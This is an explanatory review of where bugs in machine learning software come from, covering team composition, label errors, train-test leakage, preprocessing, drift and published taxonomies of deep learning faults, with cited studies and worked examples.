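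The Microsoft study also explains why ordinary programming skill is not enough. An engineer who wants to change a code library can copy it and edit the relevant part. A trained model's behaviour lies in its weights, which engineers can't edit in the same way. To use the model on a different kind of input, they may have to retrain or replace it, which takes new data and machine learning knowledge that many engineers lack. Amershi and colleagues concluded that teams almost always need people who can build, evaluate and tune models from scratch. This is less generally true now than it was in 2019, because many teams only write prompts, but those teams still have to judge whether the model's answers are good enough.

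### From friction to faults

None of this connects a team's make-up to the number of bugs in its code. Cynthia, Almarimi and Roy (2025), in *How Do Community Smells Influence Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Projects?*, went further and compared signs of poor teamwork with "TODO" comments and other admitted technical debt. They ran an automatic detector on 6,469 releases of 155 open-source ML projects to look for ten "community smells", which are patterns in commits and discussions that suggest a badly organised team. One is the silo, in which subgroups of developers hardly communicate.

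Silos appeared in 117 of the 155 projects. Cynthia and colleagues examined the link between community smells and technical debt in a smaller sample of 36 projects. In 22 of them, releases with more community smells had significantly more admitted debt, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.73 (1 is a perfect correlation). The link appeared in 14 of the 17 medium and large projects but in only 8 of the 19 small ones.

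Cynthia and colleagues say that their methods show co-occurrence, not causation. Project growth could produce such correlations without any causal link. They counted smells and debt comments in each release without adjusting for the amount of code or the number of contributors. Both counts tend to rise as a project grows, and two counts that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. Their trend analysis found that both often rose from release to release. In two large projects, however, releases with more slow and shallow discussion had less admitted debt.

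The study also provides little information about professional background, because the detector can't distinguish a silo of five data scientists from a silo of five web developers. As explained in the previous section, a "TODO" comment is also often not about a bug.

Wen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Code Ownership in Open-Source AI Software Security*, used recorded faults, specifically published security vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and OpenCV. They examined whether vulnerable files had more minor contributors, meaning people who had made less than 10 percent of the commits to a file. If many people each know a little about a file, mistakes might arise between them, as they might between people from different professions.

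The share of minor contributors correlated only weakly, at 0.23, with whether a file was vulnerable. When Wen and colleagues compared ranks, file size had a stronger correlation, 0.40, so part of the effect may be that big files attract both more people and more bugs. The comparison is also doubtful because the vulnerable files came from the history of all five projects, while the files counted as safe all came from the latest version of TensorFlow. Any difference between TensorFlow and the other projects, or between old code and new, could look like an effect of ownership. Wen and colleagues report stronger correlations, of 0.6 to 0.7, but those relate the number and share of contributors to a file's age when the vulnerability was discovered. Older files have had more time to collect contributors, so these correlations are hardly evidence about what makes code vulnerable.

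Research on conventional software gives the idea somewhat better support. According to Wen and colleagues, a 2011 study of Windows Vista and Windows 7 found a strong link between minor contributors and failures before release, and a weaker link after release. A replication on open-source Java projects found much lower correlations, but a later study of Office and Windows again found significant ones. If scattered responsibility leads to bugs, it does so in ordinary software too, so it would explain extra bugs in deep learning only if responsibility is more scattered there.

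### Who writes open-source ML products?

In open-source products, responsibility often seems less scattered than the argument assumes. Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Product Beyond the Model*, searched GitHub for finished products that contain a machine-learned model, such as a plant identifier or a video-conferencing program, and found 262. They studied 30 in detail, spending 10 to 15 hours on each. For every product, they identified the core contributors, who together made 80 percent of the commits, and looked up their backgrounds on public profiles.

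Of the 92 core contributors whose background is known, 74 were software engineers and only 10 specialised in machine learning. Thirteen of the 30 products had a single core contributor. In the larger teams, people of either background commonly worked on both the ML code and the rest of the product. Some cooperation may have gone unrecorded, since one product's data team never appeared in the record of changes to the ML code. Still, hand-offs between professions cannot be the usual source of bugs in products that one engineer wrote almost alone.

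This affects how to interpret the bug counts in the previous section, which came from open-source projects. Those projects are not the same as these 30, and some are libraries, but if their teams are similar, their bugs are weak evidence about hand-offs between departments in large companies. They may be better evidence about engineers who use machine learning without having studied it. The interview study covered companies in which hand-offs are common but bug records are private. The evidence about teams therefore comes largely from different sources than the evidence about bugs.

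A direct test of whether a team's training affects how many bugs it writes would record the training of the people who wrote each piece of code and count the bugs later found in it, comparing code of similar size and difficulty. Morovati and colleagues found that the developers who fix ML bugs are as experienced as those who fix non-ML bugs, but they measured experience by earlier commits, which do not show what someone studied, and the person who fixes a bug is often not the one who wrote it. Job titles are slightly better evidence of training. Ren, Kästner and colleagues found that people who discussed issues in ML frameworks were more likely than those who did so in conventional frameworks to describe themselves as both engineer and researcher. The issues in ML frameworks were still about as hard to fix as those in conventional ones, which might mean that combined skills help with difficult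 code, or only that the code was no more difficult.

### Other explanations for the same bugs

Several other causes would produce the same complaints and the same bugs, even in a team whose members all had both kinds of training.

Immature tools are one cause of bugs. Amershi and colleagues noted in 2019 that engineers had excellent systems for tracking versions of code but nothing as good for data, whose format could change several times a day. One careful person can remember which version of the data went with which model, but not across a large project. The frameworks were also changing quickly. Slowdowns that appeared after an update made up 20 percent of the sampled issues in ML frameworks and 12 percent in conventional ones, and Ren, Kästner and colleagues suggest the field's rapid development may be the reason.

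Bugs also arise because much ML code begins as an experiment. A data scientist may try thirty versions of a model and delete twenty-nine, so writing tests and documentation for each would waste time, and an expert software engineer might reasonably skip them too. This becomes a problem when a manager wants the version that works in the product next week. Nineteen of the 45 people whom Nahar and colleagues interviewed said that the uncertainty of ML work made it hard to estimate how long a project would take, and some teams ran out of time and deployed models they considered substandard. Better planning would help here more than a different mix of people.

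The work may also just be hard. Amershi and colleagues describe how models in the same system become entangled, so that improving one can make the whole system worse. Suppose a speech recogniser often transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", and a second model has learned to correct this from context. If the team fixes the recogniser without retraining the second model, that model may start changing "fifty" to "fifteen" where "fifty" was correct. Even one person who understood both models perfectly might not foresee this without testing them together.

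These explanations can all be partly true, and they overlap, since poor tools make a hand-off riskier. Team composition is most convincing as an explanation for bugs at a boundary, like the phone company's two ways of filling a gap. It is much less convincing for a mistake like the missing gradient reset, which one person can make and overlook in a single training script. Given the same task, people trained in both fields should produce far fewer bugs than pairs of specialists if composition is the main cause, and about as many if the main cause is the difficulty of the work.

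### When an AI agent writes the code

AI coding agents, which write and edit programs from plain-language instructions, make it harder to say who is on the team. In principle, an agent can supply the engineering that a data scientist lacks or the statistics that an engineer lacks. Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, have mostly worried about the people who submit the agents' work. *To Ban or not to Ban?*, a study of how projects govern such contributions, describes maintainers in 2026 who face a backlog of AI-written changes to review and doubt that the contributors can explain them. In *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of project policies, all 34 projects that restrict AI contributions without banning them cited both code quality and the need for contributors to understand what they submit.

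That second reason closely matches the worry about hand-offs, because a contributor who cannot explain the code leaves the reviewer to work out its assumptions alone. But these reasons come from maintainers of open-source software in general. They do not show how often agents make mistakes in ML code, or whether a data scientist with an agent produces fewer bugs than one without. Both questions still need good evidence.

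## How does dependence on data lead to bugs?

A faultless training program can still produce a bad model, because the data determines much of what the model does. In conventional programming, people write the rules themselves. In machine learning, as a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM describes it, developers supply examples and a measure of success, and a learning algorithm "compiles" them into a program. A wrong example therefore resembles a wrong line of source code, but most of the protections programmers have against wrong lines do not work on data.

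### Safeguards that code has and data lacks

The classic account of this problem is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), in which Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described what made live ML systems expensive to maintain.

Many programming languages give every value a type and reject operations that make no sense, such as dividing a name by a date. Sculley and colleagues complained that ML systems too often pass values as plain numbers, with no record of what they mean. In the digit classifier, 3 and 8 are both valid labels, so no type check would catch a picture of a 3 labeled 8.

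A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, stops with an error if the code calls a function that a programmer has deleted. A model can lose data it depends on without causing an error, as in an example from Sculley and colleagues. A company introduces new product numbers and, to ease the change, gives its model both the old and the new ones. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The program keeps running, but its predictions get worse for some products because the model still relies on their old numbers. In 2015, tools that could trace such dependencies were much rarer than compilers.

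Unit tests, which run a small piece of code on a known input and check the output, are also less useful when a system depends on data. Sculley and colleagues argued that if data replaces code, developers should test the data too, at least with basic sanity checks. Such checks can catch an age of 300, but not an age of 45 that should have been 54. Someone has to look at an example again to test whether its label is right.

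Finally, retraining can alter every weight in a model at once, so reviewers can't check it line by line as they would a code change. Lai and colleagues point out that developers may resolve an issue by retraining without changing any code or configuration in the repository, so anyone who counts faults from code changes will miss the fault. Even correcting an input can make predictions worse, as in the previous section's example of "fifteen" and "fifty". Sculley and colleagues summed up such effects as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

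Tools for versioning and checking datasets have become more common since 2015. They can show, for example, that 400 labels changed on a given day, but not whether the new labels are correct.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels in the test data make the score wrong, even if the model is good. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and has a true accuracy of 0.95, but 10 percent of the test labels have flipped at random. The model gets credit when its answer and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give:

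0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

Even a perfect model would score only 90 percent on this test because some of the test labels are wrong. A developer who sees a model stuck at 86 percent may spend weeks changing the network instead of correcting the labels.

Random labelling errors leave models in the right order. A second model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.82 and still come second, although the gap would shrink from five points to four. But people who label data tend to confuse similar things, and the training labels often contain the same confusions as the test labels. A model can then learn these mistakes and score higher by repeating them on the test.

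Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers confirmed that about half of them were wrong. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15 percent in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 percent in a collection of doodles. Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked. But on the mislabelled items, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often, and the right ones less often, than smaller networks did. If such items had been 6 percent more prevalent in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an 18-layer network would have outperformed a 50-layer one on corrected labels.

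This method could not find all of ImageNet's label errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images, including those that no algorithm had flagged. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 percent. That 12 percent includes the 3.8 percent of images that showed nothing from any of the thousand categories.

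The new labels raised the accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, only from 91.3 to 91.4 percent, but raised that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5 to 77.6 percent. On images with one valid category that the original label had missed, GPT-5.4 was right 46 percent of the time and EVA-02 36 percent. This is what one would expect if EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. But part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from the new scoring, which accepts any valid label when an image has several. The annotators could also consult suggestions from language models similar to GPT-5.4, which may have biased the new labels in its favour.

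Specialised datasets can have much higher error rates. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined samples from two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, and found errors in about 42 percent of the items. Leading language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher after the errors were corrected.

### Preprocessing, balance and quantity

Preprocessing turns raw data into the numbers that a network receives, and leaving out a step rarely causes a crash. Suppose a model uses a person's age, 40, and income, 50,000. In the first layer, each weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the gradient for the income weight can be 1,250 times as large as the gradient for the age weight. A learning rate small enough for the income weight hardly changes the age weight. Developers normally rescale both inputs to a similar range. If they forget, the loss may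 jump around or fall very slowly, and they may blame the learning rate.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) removed input rescaling from two models that predict which code changes will introduce defects. Gradients became extreme in 70 percent of one model's runs and 77 percent of the other's. In the affected layers, they ranged from about −4.2 to 2.8, compared with −0.95 to 0.86 in normal training. Preprocessing can also be done incorrectly, for instance by scaling some inputs from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1.

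Unbalanced data causes a different problem. In a dataset of bug reports from the Hadoop project, only 2.7 percent are duplicates of earlier reports. A model that never identifies a duplicate would be right about 97 percent of the time on such data, much like the cancer classifier described earlier. During training, examples with the common answer supply most of the gradient, so the developer can see high accuracy and a quickly falling loss while the model learns almost nothing about the rare cases.

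Correcting for a rare class in the data can introduce a bug. A popular method called SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending similar real ones. If a developer does this before splitting the data into training and test sets, an artificial training example may be blended from a test example. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset about customers who leave a phone company, found that this order of steps inflated accuracy with SMOTE, but not when developers instead gave rare examples more weight in training, which creates no new data.

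A shortage of data can also be hard to notice, because a dataset with many files may contain few distinct examples. Security researchers often turn malicious programs into images and train networks to recognise each one's family. According to *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), accuracy in this field depends on how many distinct groups of images the training set contains, and adding duplicates does not bring the same benefit. With too few distinct examples, a network memorises the ones it has. Accuracy is then usually much lower on validation data than on training data, but this gap disappears if the validation data also contains duplicates of the training images.

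### Leakage between training and test data

Data leakage occurs when a model has access, during training, to information that it would not have in real use. The simplest form is a test item that also appears in the training data. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.80, and 20 percent of the test items are copies of training items, which the model answers perfectly. Its measured accuracy is then

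0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84

The same calculation for other models and amounts of copying gives:

| True accuracy | Measured, 20% copied | Measured, 50% copied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

Copies raise the scores of weak models most, so they hide the difference between a poor model and a good one. The developer sees only a better score than expected, and few people look for a bug when that happens.

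Training and test sets often share images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found such overlap in every dataset it analysed. The copies usually raised scores, but sometimes lowered them because the same image had different labels in the two sets.

In the malware-image study, removing duplicates reduced accuracy by between 5.3 and 10.5 points in the four datasets with substantial leakage, and caused no measurable loss in the two with little or no leakage. The study also used the published training and test sets of three datasets to compare each model's accuracy on test images with and without a near-duplicate in training. The gap was 16 points in one dataset, 22 in another and about 2 in the third. Models do not always answer copies as reliably as the worked example assumes. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), which examined questions about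 microscope images of tissue, a model did only 3 to 8 points better on leaked items. If a fifth of a test leaked and the gap was 8 points, the overall score would rise by only 1.6 points.

Even heavy leakage can leave the score unchanged. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) studied brain-tumour scans and found about ten times the 3.3 percent overlap that earlier researchers had found in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, yet removing it did not change the score. One possible reason, shown in the last row of the table, is that a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little to gain from copies. But a stable score does not prove that a model is sound, since a classifier can also reach a high score on clean data by recognising the scanner instead of the disease.

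#### Splitting by image instead of by patient

Training data can leak into a test set even when no example appears in both. A brain scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look alike. If a developer mixes the slices from all patients and splits them at random, most patients will have slices in both the training and test sets, so the network can match a test slice to its patient and output the diagnosis it learned for that patient.

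*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* tested this by giving patients random diagnoses, which left nothing medical to learn. The networks still reached 95 percent accuracy on the test data when the dataset was split by slice, but only 50 percent when it was split by patient. This is an especially clear demonstration of leakage because the true accuracy could be no better than guessing, which is 50 percent.

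Data leakage is an easy mistake to make, and it can pass from one team to the next. One version of a widely used collection of eye scans had a 92 percent overlap between its training and test sets, according to *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*. Developers who used the supplied split inherited the bug even if their own code was correct. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reviewed 44 deep learning studies of the disease and found only two that met all three of its criteria for credible results.

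#### Which kinds of leakage matter?

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes eight types of leakage. They range from having no separate test set to using an input that reveals the answer, such as a record that exists only because the outcome has already happened. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list of affected papers had reached 648, across 30 fields. The list doesn't give an error rate for deep learning, because it includes many simpler models as well as neural networks and comes from reviews meant to find errors.

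Some types of data leakage do very little harm on average. Textbooks warn developers against including test data when they calculate averages for rescaling or for filling in missing values. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested this mistake on 2,047 datasets and found that it barely inflated scores.

Some cases are more serious than the average. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers which reported that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Three had mishandled the values they filled in for missing data, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. The errors were visible only in the code and data, so readers could not have found them from the papers alone.

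#### A benchmark with both faults

Wrong labels usually lower a score and leakage usually raises it, so a benchmark with both faults can give a believable score for the wrong reasons. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, had both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in the descriptions or the tests that check solutions for 82 of these tasks (59.4 percent), so at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark is faulty. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned.

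GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible without already knowing the answer. In one case, the tests required an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it. OpenAI probed three models, each from a different company, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

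### Serving differences and drift

A model can pass a clean and correctly labelled test and still fail in use because it receives different inputs there. The phone company's two ways of filling in missing call minutes, described in the previous section, are one example. Sculley and colleagues list others that a team might have to track, such as an input that the system logged incorrectly for three days in September, or one that is available for training but not in the live product, so that engineers have to substitute something similar. Serving a language model with the wrong chat template is a similar fault. The developer sees good test results but gets complaints from users, which may take months to arrive. The interviews by Nahar and colleagues include several such cases.

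Inputs that match the training data at release may not match it a year later. Shah and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, as when a shop gains younger customers, from concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. Programs that detect duplicate bug reports are a documented case of ageing data. Researchers had evaluated most of them only on reports from before 2014, and Shah and colleagues cite a later study in which their performance fell significantly on newer reports.

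Failing to plan for drift can be a bug, though drift itself is not one in the sense used here. Sculley and colleagues describe teams that choose a threshold by hand, such as the score above which a spam filter blocks a message, and leave it in place after retraining. The new model may produce higher or lower scores for the same messages, and the old threshold will then block too many or too few.

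The model can also change its own future data. A shop's recommendation system affects what customers click on, and those clicks become training data for the next version. If the system never shows a product, it collects no evidence that customers would buy it. Retraining more often doesn't solve this, and according to the article in Communications of the ACM, very frequent retraining leaves too little time to test each version.

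### What data bugs do to training

Most of the measurements above concern scores, but Shah and colleagues looked inside the networks during training to see whether data bugs leave recognisable traces. They used two models and two datasets for each of three software engineering tasks: finding security vulnerabilities in code, spotting duplicate bug reports, and predicting defects from measurements of code such as its complexity. The datasets had serious known problems. For example, only 54 percent of the labels in one vulnerability dataset, and 80 percent in the other, were correct.

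For each task, Shah and colleagues trained 30 models on clean data and 30 with each of four defects: wrong labels, class imbalance, concept drift and missing preprocessing. They recorded the weights, gradients and biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) throughout training. The table shows the most common effects of the first three defects. The last column gives the accuracy lost by each task's two models when they showed only that effect.

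| Task | Defect | Effect in training | Models affected | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Wrong labels | Very small weights | 83% | 16.5 and 13.1 |
| Duplicate reports | Class imbalance | Overfitting, with very large biases | 85% | 9.3 and 7.5 |
| Duplicate reports | Concept drift | Widely scattered weights | 82% | 5.2 and 3.5 |
| Defect prediction | Class imbalance | Vanishing gradients | 87% | 9.0 and 9.4 |

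Vanishing gradients shrink as the framework works backwards from the output, so the first layers barely learn. In the affected models, gradients were a million times smaller at the input than at the output, compared with a hundred times in models trained on clean data. Vulnerability models normally settled after about 3.7 passes through the data, but without their usual preprocessing they had not settled after five.

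The traces depended on the task as much as on the defect. Class imbalance produced vanishing gradients in defect prediction but overfitting in duplicate detection. Wrong labels caused overfitting in only 3 percent of the duplicate-detection models. A developer who sees one of these patterns therefore has a reason to inspect the data but cannot be sure what is wrong with it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment on six more datasets, the effects appeared at similar rates, which suggests that the patterns are not limited to the first six.

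The accuracy figures show how much worse models with a particular symptom performed, whichever defect caused it, and they leave out models with no symptom or several. A team whose labels are 20 percent wrong therefore cannot use them to estimate how much the errors reduce accuracy. The reported results may also contain a mistake. For the two vulnerability models, four of the six accuracy figures under missing preprocessing match, to two decimal places, figures reported for the other defects, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the groups of models were different.

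Cleaning a dataset can lower a model's score. Shah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Croft and colleagues, which found that between 17 and 99 percent of the items in vulnerability datasets were duplicates. Performance fell by 65 percent when the model trained on clean data. Cleaning can improve what a model learns and still lower its score, because it can also remove the copies and shared mistakes that had inflated the score. A developer whose model scores lower after cleaning may have fixed a bug.

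### Doesn't all software depend on data?

Conventional programs also fail on bad data. If someone enters the wrong tax rate in a payroll system, it will pay every employee the wrong amount. One program can record a weight in pounds and another read it as kilograms, just as a training program and a live service can handle missing values differently. A postcode table goes out of date much as a model does. Differences between training and serving, and neglected drift, are therefore versions of familiar bugs, although they are harder to notice in a model because some wrong answers are normal.

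A trained model gets its rule from its data, unlike a payroll program, whose rule is written separately. Someone can read the payroll program's tax rate, compare it with the law, correct it and run the program again, and only the results that use that rate will change. In a trained model, a wrong label affects weights that the model also uses for other inputs, so nobody can point to the place where the error is stored. Correcting the label does nothing until someone retrains the model, and retraining may change answers that were right before. The article in Communications of the ACM instead distinguishes machine learning by how far the damage spreads, because a data error can make results worse for every customer and not just for one, but the payroll example shows that this isn't enough to separate it from ordinary software.

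Data also supplies the standard of correctness. An accountant can check the payroll against the tax law, but an image classifier is usually checked against test labels, which often come from the same source and the same labellers as the training data. If the same mistake occurs in both, a classifier that learns it will score higher. Label errors and leakage therefore have no close equivalent in the payroll system, where copying the test cases would not make a wrong tax rate look right.

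Learned systems tolerate isolated data errors better than conventional programs do. A wrong row in a tax table gives a wrong answer every time the program uses it, but one wrong label among a million usually makes no noticeable difference, because the correct examples outweigh it. Northcutt and colleagues note a common belief that deep learning is naturally robust to noisy training labels, which is most reasonable when the mistakes are scattered. If labellers always confuse the same two species of snake, or every image from one hospital's scanner shows a sick patient, more data of the same kind will reinforce the error.

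## Which faults recur in deep learning projects?

Since 2018, several groups of researchers have read hundreds of bug reports, code fixes and forum questions and sorted the faults they found. The same faults recur: arrays of the wrong shape, badly prepared data, networks or settings that do not suit the task, and library functions that developers called wrongly or that changed in a new version. But their ranking depends heavily on where the researchers looked, because forums, code repositories and interviews each reveal different faults.

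### The first catalogue

For *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (2018), Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, then by far the most popular deep learning framework on GitHub. They took 88 from code fixes in 11 GitHub projects and 87 from questions on Stack Overflow. They reproduced 151 of the 175. They excluded faults in the data and in TensorFlow itself.

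| Root cause | GitHub | Stack Overflow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new TensorFlow version changed an API | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Unsuitable model parameter or structure | 21 | 17 | 38 |
| API misuse | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Tensor of the wrong shape | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Confusion about how TensorFlow runs a program | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Structure that makes the program slow | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 12 | 4 | 16 |

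GitHub and Stack Overflow differ most on API changes and API misuse. A new library version breaks code already in a project, so the fix appears on GitHub. Someone who misuses a function usually notices while writing the program, asks for help on Stack Overflow and corrects the mistake before adding the code to a project. All 44 API changes caused an error, and developers could usually fix them by renaming a function or reordering its arguments, although sometimes in many files. Some of these fixes date from the upgrade to TensorFlow 1.0.

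Unsuitable parameters and structures were much less likely to cause an error. Only 4 of the 38 did, while 23 led to poor accuracy or other bad results. In one of these cases, a classifier that had to answer 0 or 1 never got above 69 percent accuracy, about what it would have scored by always answering 0. Its developer tried different optimizers, loss functions and batch sizes without success. The program was comparing the network's raw outputs with the correct answers without first converting those outputs to probabilities between 0 and 1.

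Another program, written as a tutorial by a TensorFlow expert, ran well on its original data but crashed on someone else's after about 8,000 training steps. For each possible answer, it calculated a loss of −y log p, where y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and p is the probability the network gives to that answer. As the network became more confident, some values of p for wrong answers reached zero. The program then multiplied 0 by the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity, and the result was not a number. The error message pointed to a different line from the one at fault. The recommended fix was to add a tiny constant to p before taking the logarithm.

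The confusion about how TensorFlow runs a program was largely specific to TensorFlow 1, which built a plan of the whole computation before executing it. One developer used an ordinary `if` to make a layer behave differently in training and in testing. Python evaluated the `if` only once, while TensorFlow was building the plan, so the layer behaved the same way in both. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, normally runs each operation immediately, although a similar mistake is still possible in functions that a developer chooses to compile.

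### Five libraries instead of one

In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) extended the search for bugs to Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch (the predecessor of PyTorch). They found 415 bugs in 2,716 well-rated Stack Overflow posts and 555 in 500 GitHub fixes. The main percentages they report are based on the Stack Overflow posts.

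The most common type, at 26 percent, was what Islam and colleagues call a data bug, meaning that the developer had not properly formatted or cleaned the input before it entered the network. (The term is broader in the previous section, where it includes wrong labels.) Faulty logic in the model's structure came second, and the two types together made up more than 48 percent of the bugs. Islam and colleagues also sorted the bugs by stage and found that 32 percent arose in data preparation, 27 percent in training and 23 percent in the choice of model.

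Two of their examples show that a data bug can either crash a program or produce wrong output without an error message. In the first, a developer's function for reading image files returned a list containing a single number, but the next function needed the number itself, so the program stopped with a type error. In the second, a developer wanted to display a handwritten digit whose pixel values lay between 0 and 1. The program converted them to whole numbers, which turned every value below 1 into 0, and displayed a black square with no error message. Multiplying the values by 255 before the conversion fixed the problem.

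More than 66 percent of the bugs in the posts caused a crash, close to the 64 percent that led to an error in the TensorFlow study. Islam and colleagues took their categories of root cause from Zhang and colleagues but changed some of the definitions. Zhang and colleagues used "structure inefficiency" for programs that ran slowly, and it covered 3 of their 175 bugs. Islam and colleagues used it for models that perform badly, and it covered about a fifth of the bugs in the posts. In one post, a digit recogniser's accuracy stayed at 55 percent from the second pass through the data to the tenth. It improved when the developer replaced the Adam optimizer with plain gradient descent. Because the definitions differ, the two figures don't show that a rare fault became common within a year.

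The forum posts and GitHub fixes differed again on API changes, which caused 9 percent of the TensorFlow bugs in the posts and 58 percent of those in the fixes. For Keras, the figures were 7 and 51 percent. In one such change, Keras renamed the argument that sets the number of passes through the data, so a program written for one version stopped with an error under the other.

### Where in the system the fault lies

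Humbatova and colleagues built their own categories from the faults they found. They read 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 311 commits, and 271 issues and pull requests. Of these 1,059 items, only 149 contained a fault specific to deep learning that they could trace to its cause. They discarded the rest, including ordinary programming mistakes such as a loop with the wrong stopping condition. They then added 226 faults from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, and sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings.

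Model faults are mistakes in the type or layout of the network. For example, a developer may choose a recurrent network, which reads its input in sequence, for a task that needs a convolutional one, which looks for local patterns. One interviewee improved a speech recogniser by changing its activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its total input to produce its output.

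Faults in tensors and inputs concern the shape, type or format of data. One interviewee had used a transposed array, with its rows and columns swapped. If the array is 5×10, the next multiplication will probably fail, because the swapped version is 10×5. If it is 10×10, the shapes still match and the program continues with the wrong numbers.

Training is the largest category, with 52.5 percent of the faults, because it includes the training data and its preprocessing, the hyperparameters, the loss function, the optimizer and the testing of the trained model. One team had a loss function that let the model predict one class very well and the others poorly. Other programs tried to resume training from a missing checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

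GPU faults include referring to the wrong GPU and failing to move data to the right one. The last category, API faults, covers calls that are wrong, missing or in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues describe a program with a misplaced call. It created its weights, called a function that gave all existing variables their starting values, and then created its optimizer. This worked with plain gradient descent, which needs no variables of its own. But the Adam optimizer keeps running averages for every weight, so switching to it created new variables after the function had run, and the program stopped at the first variable without a starting value. The fix was to move one line so that the optimizer was created before the function was called.

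The most frequent faults differed by source. The table combines the five most frequent from repositories and forums with the five most frequent from interviews.

| Fault | Repositories and forums (149 faults) | Interviews (226 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong input shape for a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong API usage | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong input shape for a function | 6 | 0 |
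| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 |

Missing preprocessing is the only fault among the five most common both in repositories and forums and in interviews. The three kinds of shape mistake make up 29 percent of the faults from repositories and forums but only 3 percent of those from interviews. A wrong shape produces an error message that a developer can paste into a question, and a stranger can often answer it by reading a few lines of code, but can't do much about a shortage of training data. Interviewees who were among Stack Overflow's most active answerers agreed that the questions there do not fully represent the problems of a real project.

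Humbatova and colleagues then asked 21 other developers which kinds of fault they had met and how hard each was to find and fix. Problems with training data were the most common, met by 95 percent of the developers, and 78 percent of those who rated the effort they took said it was high. Two thirds had met wrong tensor shapes, and none of them rated the effort as high. So the faults that are common in forums and repositories are often easy to find and fix, and a tool that caught every shape mistake would save developers less time than the number of such mistakes suggests.

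Humbatova and colleagues left API changes out of their taxonomy because they regarded them as a problem for any software that uses libraries. API changes were the most frequent cause in the first catalogue, however, and developers still struggled with them. Incompatible library versions were one of the main complaints in the interviews.

### Do the older categories fit later bugs?

Morovati and colleagues applied both sets of categories to the 109 ML bugs from the 40 projects described earlier. Humbatova and colleagues' five categories covered all but nine. Training was again the largest category, at 52.7 percent.

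That figure is almost identical to the earlier 52.5 percent, but partly by coincidence. Humbatova and colleagues got about four times as many training faults from interviews as from repositories and forums, so training accounted for only about a quarter of the faults they took from written sources. Morovati and colleagues, who used only GitHub, found roughly twice that share, perhaps because their sample included a library for organising training runs.

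The nine bugs that did not fit arose after or around training, when developers saved or loaded a model, deployed it, used it for predictions or monitored it. In one example from the TensorFlow catalogue, a program for predicting video frames loaded a trained model and then ran the function that sets starting values, which replaced every trained weight with a random number. A user who got blurred images compared the loss on two datasets, saw similar curves and concluded that the training had been sound.

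The root causes listed by Islam and colleagues fitted much less well. Morovati and colleagues could not place 72.5 percent of the bugs, 79 of the 109, under any of the nine causes, which mostly concern APIs, documentation and the model's parameters and structure. They sorted these 79 again with labels from a study of bugs inside deep learning libraries:

| Root cause | Share of the 79 bugs |
|---|---|
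| Logic error | 36.7% |
| Configuration error | 19.0% |
| Processing | 15.2% |
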